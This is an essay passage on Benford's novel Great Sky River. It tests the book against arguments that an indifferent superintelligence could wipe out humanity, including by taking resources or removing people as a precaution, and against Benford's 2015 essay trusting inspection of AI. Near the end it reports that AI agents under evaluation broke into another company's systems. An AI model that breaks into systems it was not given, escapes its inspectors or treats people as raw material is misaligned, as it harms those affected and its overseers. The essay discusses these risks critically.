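It is harder to say why a machine should need to understand people. One possibility is that they face death in a way it can't. Its mind survives the loss of any one body, so it has never been in the position Fanny was in in the valley, and the selves inside Benford's larger anthology minds don't even feel a need to survive. Everything the Bishops do, including running, loving their children and caring for the Aspects, depends on their mortality. If this is what fascinates the Mantis, its curiosity about death gives it a reason to keep killing them.

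The Mantis need not hate anyone to do this. It values humans more than any other mech in the book does, and it would probably be sorry if they died out. But it values them as a sculptor values good marble, which he may search for, pay dearly for and protect from the weather before he carves it. To care about people's welfare, it would have to consider whether what happens to them is good or bad for them, and sometimes give up a piece of work for that reason. It never does so in the published accounts of the novel. According to Kirkus, it lets the Bishops leave because it has other people to use.

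The Bishops' one hope against the other mechs was to stay small and go unnoticed, which can work against a factory guard. The Mantis's interest also takes away that hope, because it has come looking for them and prizes them more as they become rarer.

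## Is the novel a warning about AI?

Benford gives little support to reading the novel as an early warning about AI. In his essays from the 1980s he was thinking about aliens, and in 2015 he told people not to be afraid of AI. The book can look like a warning today because, on the disregard reading, the mechs bring the humans of Snowglade close to extinction without caring about them either way. About twenty years after the novel came out, the same idea became one of the best-known arguments about the risks of AI.

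### Danger without hatred

The most quoted version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, he wrote that an AI with no feelings about you either way could still have another use for your atoms.

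That sentence rests on two claims, which Yudkowsky later put to the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubts the danger. In the version Caplan (2016) quotes, the first claim is that intelligence can serve any goal, so a clever machine is not automatically kind. The second is that a machine gives something up by sparing people. If its only goal is to make paperclips, it could make some out of you, so leaving you alive means fewer paperclips. Caplan immediately agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he found the rest of the first claim too full of jargon to judge.

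In *But why would the AI kill us*, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues that a machine with a whole universe to mine would still use Earth's resources, because it wouldn't have to choose between the two. This is his answer to a common objection. He says the machine would take the energy in plants and animals as long as it gained more than it spent collecting it. It would also take the sun's energy, and if it enclosed the sun, people would freeze even if it never touched them. He adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, so the machine might get rid of them as a precaution.

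The saga has something close to both dangers. The mechs dry out Snowglade, and in *Furious Gulf* they fear the information that humans may carry. A reader of Benford would find little in Soares's post surprising.

Soares also considers whether people could survive by being useful. He says humans keep cows because they don't yet know how to turn a cow's parts into something they want more. A capable enough AI would take its trading partners apart once it could build better ones from the pieces. On this view, Hatchet's bargain with the Mantis would last only until the Mantis found something better than people at burglary.

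The novel complicates another of Soares's points. Many horses lost their jobs to the car, and Soares thinks the remaining ones are here because some people like having horses around. He says we would be safe with an AI that cared about us and liked having us around, provided it didn't prefer the puppets it could make from our bodies. The Mantis fits that exception almost exactly. It enjoys having humans around but takes them apart because it prefers what it makes from them.

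Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict, in a passage quoted in PrometheusRoot's summary of the same title, "AIs that will not hate us" but will pursue strange preferences until humans are extinct. They add in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* that a machine could find something more efficient than a human for nearly any task, and that it probably wouldn't care about us even slightly.

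The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with about half of what they say, but thinks their book proves "a fair bit less than what it states". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers the matter open. The Argument's reviewer also thinks most people are calm because they doubt anyone can or will build a superintelligence, not because they are sure one would be harmless. *Great Sky River* can't resolve that doubt, because its superintelligences already exist when the novel opens. It can only help readers imagine living beside them.

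Some readers treat the saga as a picture of where AI could lead. Centauri Dreams' *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures* (2020), which discusses how to recognize alien technology, mentions Benford's novels as one exploration of a future with generally intelligent machines. The writer believes that we are already moving quickly towards such machines, which would cope with space much better than we do, and says that the humans in the novels have to live like mice in a human world.

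There is no evidence that Yudkowsky got the idea from Benford. Nobody would need to borrow it, since people have cleared land without hating the animals on it for as long as there have been farms.

### A book about aliens

The main difficulty with calling the novel a warning about AI is that nobody in it makes the mistake the warning is about. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the people who build the machine. In PrometheusRoot's summary, their argument depends on developers growing a modern AI by training it rather than designing it piece by piece, so the result can differ from what they were training for. A novel about this would need developers, a training process and a point at which someone could have stopped. *Great Sky River* has none of these. Other species built the mechs' ancestors and were gone long before humans arrived. The Bishops barely know how to mend their own armour, so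 they can hardly learn how to give a machine the right goals.

Another difference is that the mechs' goals come from natural selection, while developers choose what to train an AI for, even if they do it badly. Developers can also test the AI and train it again, which nobody could do with the mechs.

The novel's backstory comes closer to a warning about AI than its plot does. In 2015 the website Edge asked public intellectuals about machines that think, and MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* collects extracts from their answers. In one extract, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich sees no danger of a runaway process in machines that run experiments, make discoveries or design better machines. He thinks the danger begins when a machine can give its offspring autonomy and resources of their own. Someone in the novel's past evidently let that happen, but Benford covers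 it in a few lines of background, and the builders are already dead when the story takes place.

Google's co-founder Larry Page seems to have expected a future rather like the one in Benford's novel. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, quotes a newspaper's account of an argument between Page and Elon Musk. Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. Benford's galaxy roughly fits both predictions.

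Benford's own essays suggest that the problem he had in mind was how to portray the alien, rather than the danger of AI. In *Aliens and Knowability*, Benford (1980) divided the aliens of science fiction into two sorts. "Anthropocentric" aliens exaggerate human traits and serve as a mirror for our own problems. "Unknowable" aliens have an "essential strangeness" that no comparison with people removes, and his model for meeting one was the human encounter with God. In *Effing the Ineffable*, published a year before the novel, Benford (1986) wrote that science fiction's crucial contribution is to make the reader experience the alien. He also admitted that "one cannot depict the totally alien", since a writer has only human words and human readers.

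The critic Carl Malmgren uses both essays in his account of aliens in fiction. In *Self and Other in SF* (1993), he writes that meeting an unknowable alien is "an experience to be undergone, not a lesson to be learned". If Benford was aiming for that kind of experience, any advice about AI that readers take from the novel is something he wasn't especially trying to give.

Benford only partly succeeded in making the mechs alien. The Mantis is strange, but it talks like a human naturalist, and the machine minds in *Furious Gulf* argue like members of a human committee. To that extent the mechs do reflect people, but they reflect how people treat rats and cattle, which has little to do with how engineers treat software.

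Benford himself has expressed distrust of readings of this kind. Winter (2014), in *All Hail the Slide Rule?*, a review of several books including Slusser's study, mentions an interview in which Benford was sceptical about treating science fiction as a "mask over social comment". Winter doesn't think this settles much, because he considers Benford's 1983 novel *Against Infinity*, in which Earth is a socialist dystopia and free-market settlers spread out into space, an explicit political allegory. Even so, Benford's remark makes it less likely that he planned *Great Sky River* as a message about computers.

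Benford's interest in aliens may explain why the novel looks like a warning anyway. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky makes fun of old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. He says the artist never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive. Benford makes much the same complaint about anthropocentric aliens, and Yudkowsky applies it to machines. A novelist who removes human feelings from a machine removes its pity along with its hatred, and can end up with the kind of AI Yudkowsky considers dangerous without meaning to say anything about AI.

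The book illustrates well how indifference kills, but it is a poor guide to how anyone would come to build an indifferent machine.

### "Fear Not The AI"

Benford was reassuring when he wrote about real AI. His answer to the 2015 Edge question, *Fear Not The AI* (Benford, 2015), calls Frankenstein an enduring but misleading icon and gives several reasons for staying calm.

Benford first argues that any AI able to act in the physical world will go through field trials and limited use while sceptical people inspect it, and that "our fears are our best defense". If the designers are smart about it, he thinks there is zero chance that a self-driving car's program will suddenly and deliberately kill its passenger.

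Benford then concedes that some future sabotage programs might well escape inspection. Computer viruses, the first of which he says he invented in 1969, have been in an arms race with virus detectors ever since. Sabotage programs such as Stuxnet are far worse than viruses, and future ones could mutate and evolve by chance where nobody is looking. If they spread their computation over many systems, an investigator who found one part might not see that it belonged to a larger whole. But he argues that defensive programs evolve too, and that evolution goes faster when somebody directs it.

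The passage is odd for a reassuring essay because it comes close to describing the mechs. The mechs also evolved blindly, and the Bishops make the same mistake about the Mantis as the investigator. Nobody on Snowglade was running the defensive programs.

Next he argues that humans are "damned hard to kill". We have outlasted predators, climate changes and rival hominids, and the forest goes silent when we walk through it. He thinks we enjoy football because chasing a small, jumpy ball resembles running down a rabbit. An AI that tried to take over would therefore face an angry, clever species in the material world, which is our home ground. West quotes an interview in Benford's 2014 guide to the saga. When asked whether our species will survive this century, Benford replies "Sure, easily" and gives the same argument in nearly the same words.

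The humans of *Great Sky River* survive, which in a sense supports his view, but only as a hunted remnant. They are as tough and bad-tempered as he could wish, and this has kept a few of them alive but has given them no say in what happens to their planet.

The novel also shows the flaw in the point about home ground, which assumes that machines are good with numbers but clumsy with physical things. The mechs have bodies, factories and weapons, and they have made Snowglade their own ground by remaking its climate. Benford's argument works best against an enemy that comes to fight. A temper is useful against a Lancer but has no effect on a drought, and an indifferent machine might never send anything to fight.

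Benford's temperament may partly explain the difference in tone between the essay and the novel. He told Ward in 2019 that he was always an optimist like the American science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, and that he didn't care to let nihilism into his work. That outlook would fit the novel, in which the last Bishops escape in a starship.

Benford describes a loss of self-confidence as "the only real worry". Software has already taken over the work of secretaries, middle managers and route planners, and he says most of these workers move on without feeling crushed. He is less sure how people would cope with machines that outdid them at the highest levels of thought. In 2015 he saw this as a small, distant threat that might never arrive, and he suggested looking again in a decade or two.

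Benford thought the cloud was far off because originality was "so far utterly undemonstrated in AIs". Nobody understood originality even in people, he thought, and it seemed to depend on the unconscious. The physicist Paul Dirac once told him that his famous equation came to him as he crossed a bridge near Cambridge, when he wasn't thinking about the problem, and that he wrote it on the back of a pub menu. Benford had told the same story to *Locus* a few years earlier, in an interview about his 2012 novel *Bowl of Heaven*. "We don't have ideas," he concluded in the essay, "they have us", and he wondered whether an AI would need an unconscious too. He wouldn't fear a machine capable of originality, because he would have some good questions to ask it.

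### The essay eleven years later

Two events of 2026 bear on these arguments. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems, as the independent evaluator METR (August 2026) describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

This counts against Benford's trust in inspection. He expected trials to catch bad behaviour before it could hurt anyone, but here the harm began during the trial. His claim that "no adventurous algorithm" would escape its inspectors no longer holds, but his weaker claim, that some programs will get out and defenders will then catch up, still stands, since people did discover the breach and investigate it. The breach took place entirely on computers, so it is little evidence about the cars and aircraft he used as examples.

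What he wrote about originality has aged worse. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), Sophie Huiberts describes AI solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints. One is an efficient method for linear programming in which the number of arithmetic steps doesn't grow with the number of digits in the data. The other disproves a conjecture that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of a many-sided shape in any number of dimensions.

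Specialists had failed to find either answer for decades, so the AI can't have copied them. We would call a person who produced them original. Benford's example of a hard problem was reconciling general relativity with quantum mechanics, which results in optimization don't address. They also don't show whether a machine needs an unconscious. But Benford had listed human inventiveness among the reasons for trusting that we would be all right, and inventiveness is no longer unique to humans.

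The same results bring Benford's small cloud a good deal closer, since they are work at the highest level of a field. A proof can't show whether they will damage people's confidence. Benford might say that mathematicians will adapt as the route planners did, though he was careful not to promise that the people at the top would.

Neither event tests Benford's claim that humans are hard to kill, because neither a break-in at a company nor a theorem threatens anyone's survival. They also don't test his promise not to fear an original machine, which was always more about Benford than about machines. Having good questions to ask is some comfort if the machine is willing to answer them, but in the novel, the machine that talks quite willingly with Killeen had already killed Fanny.
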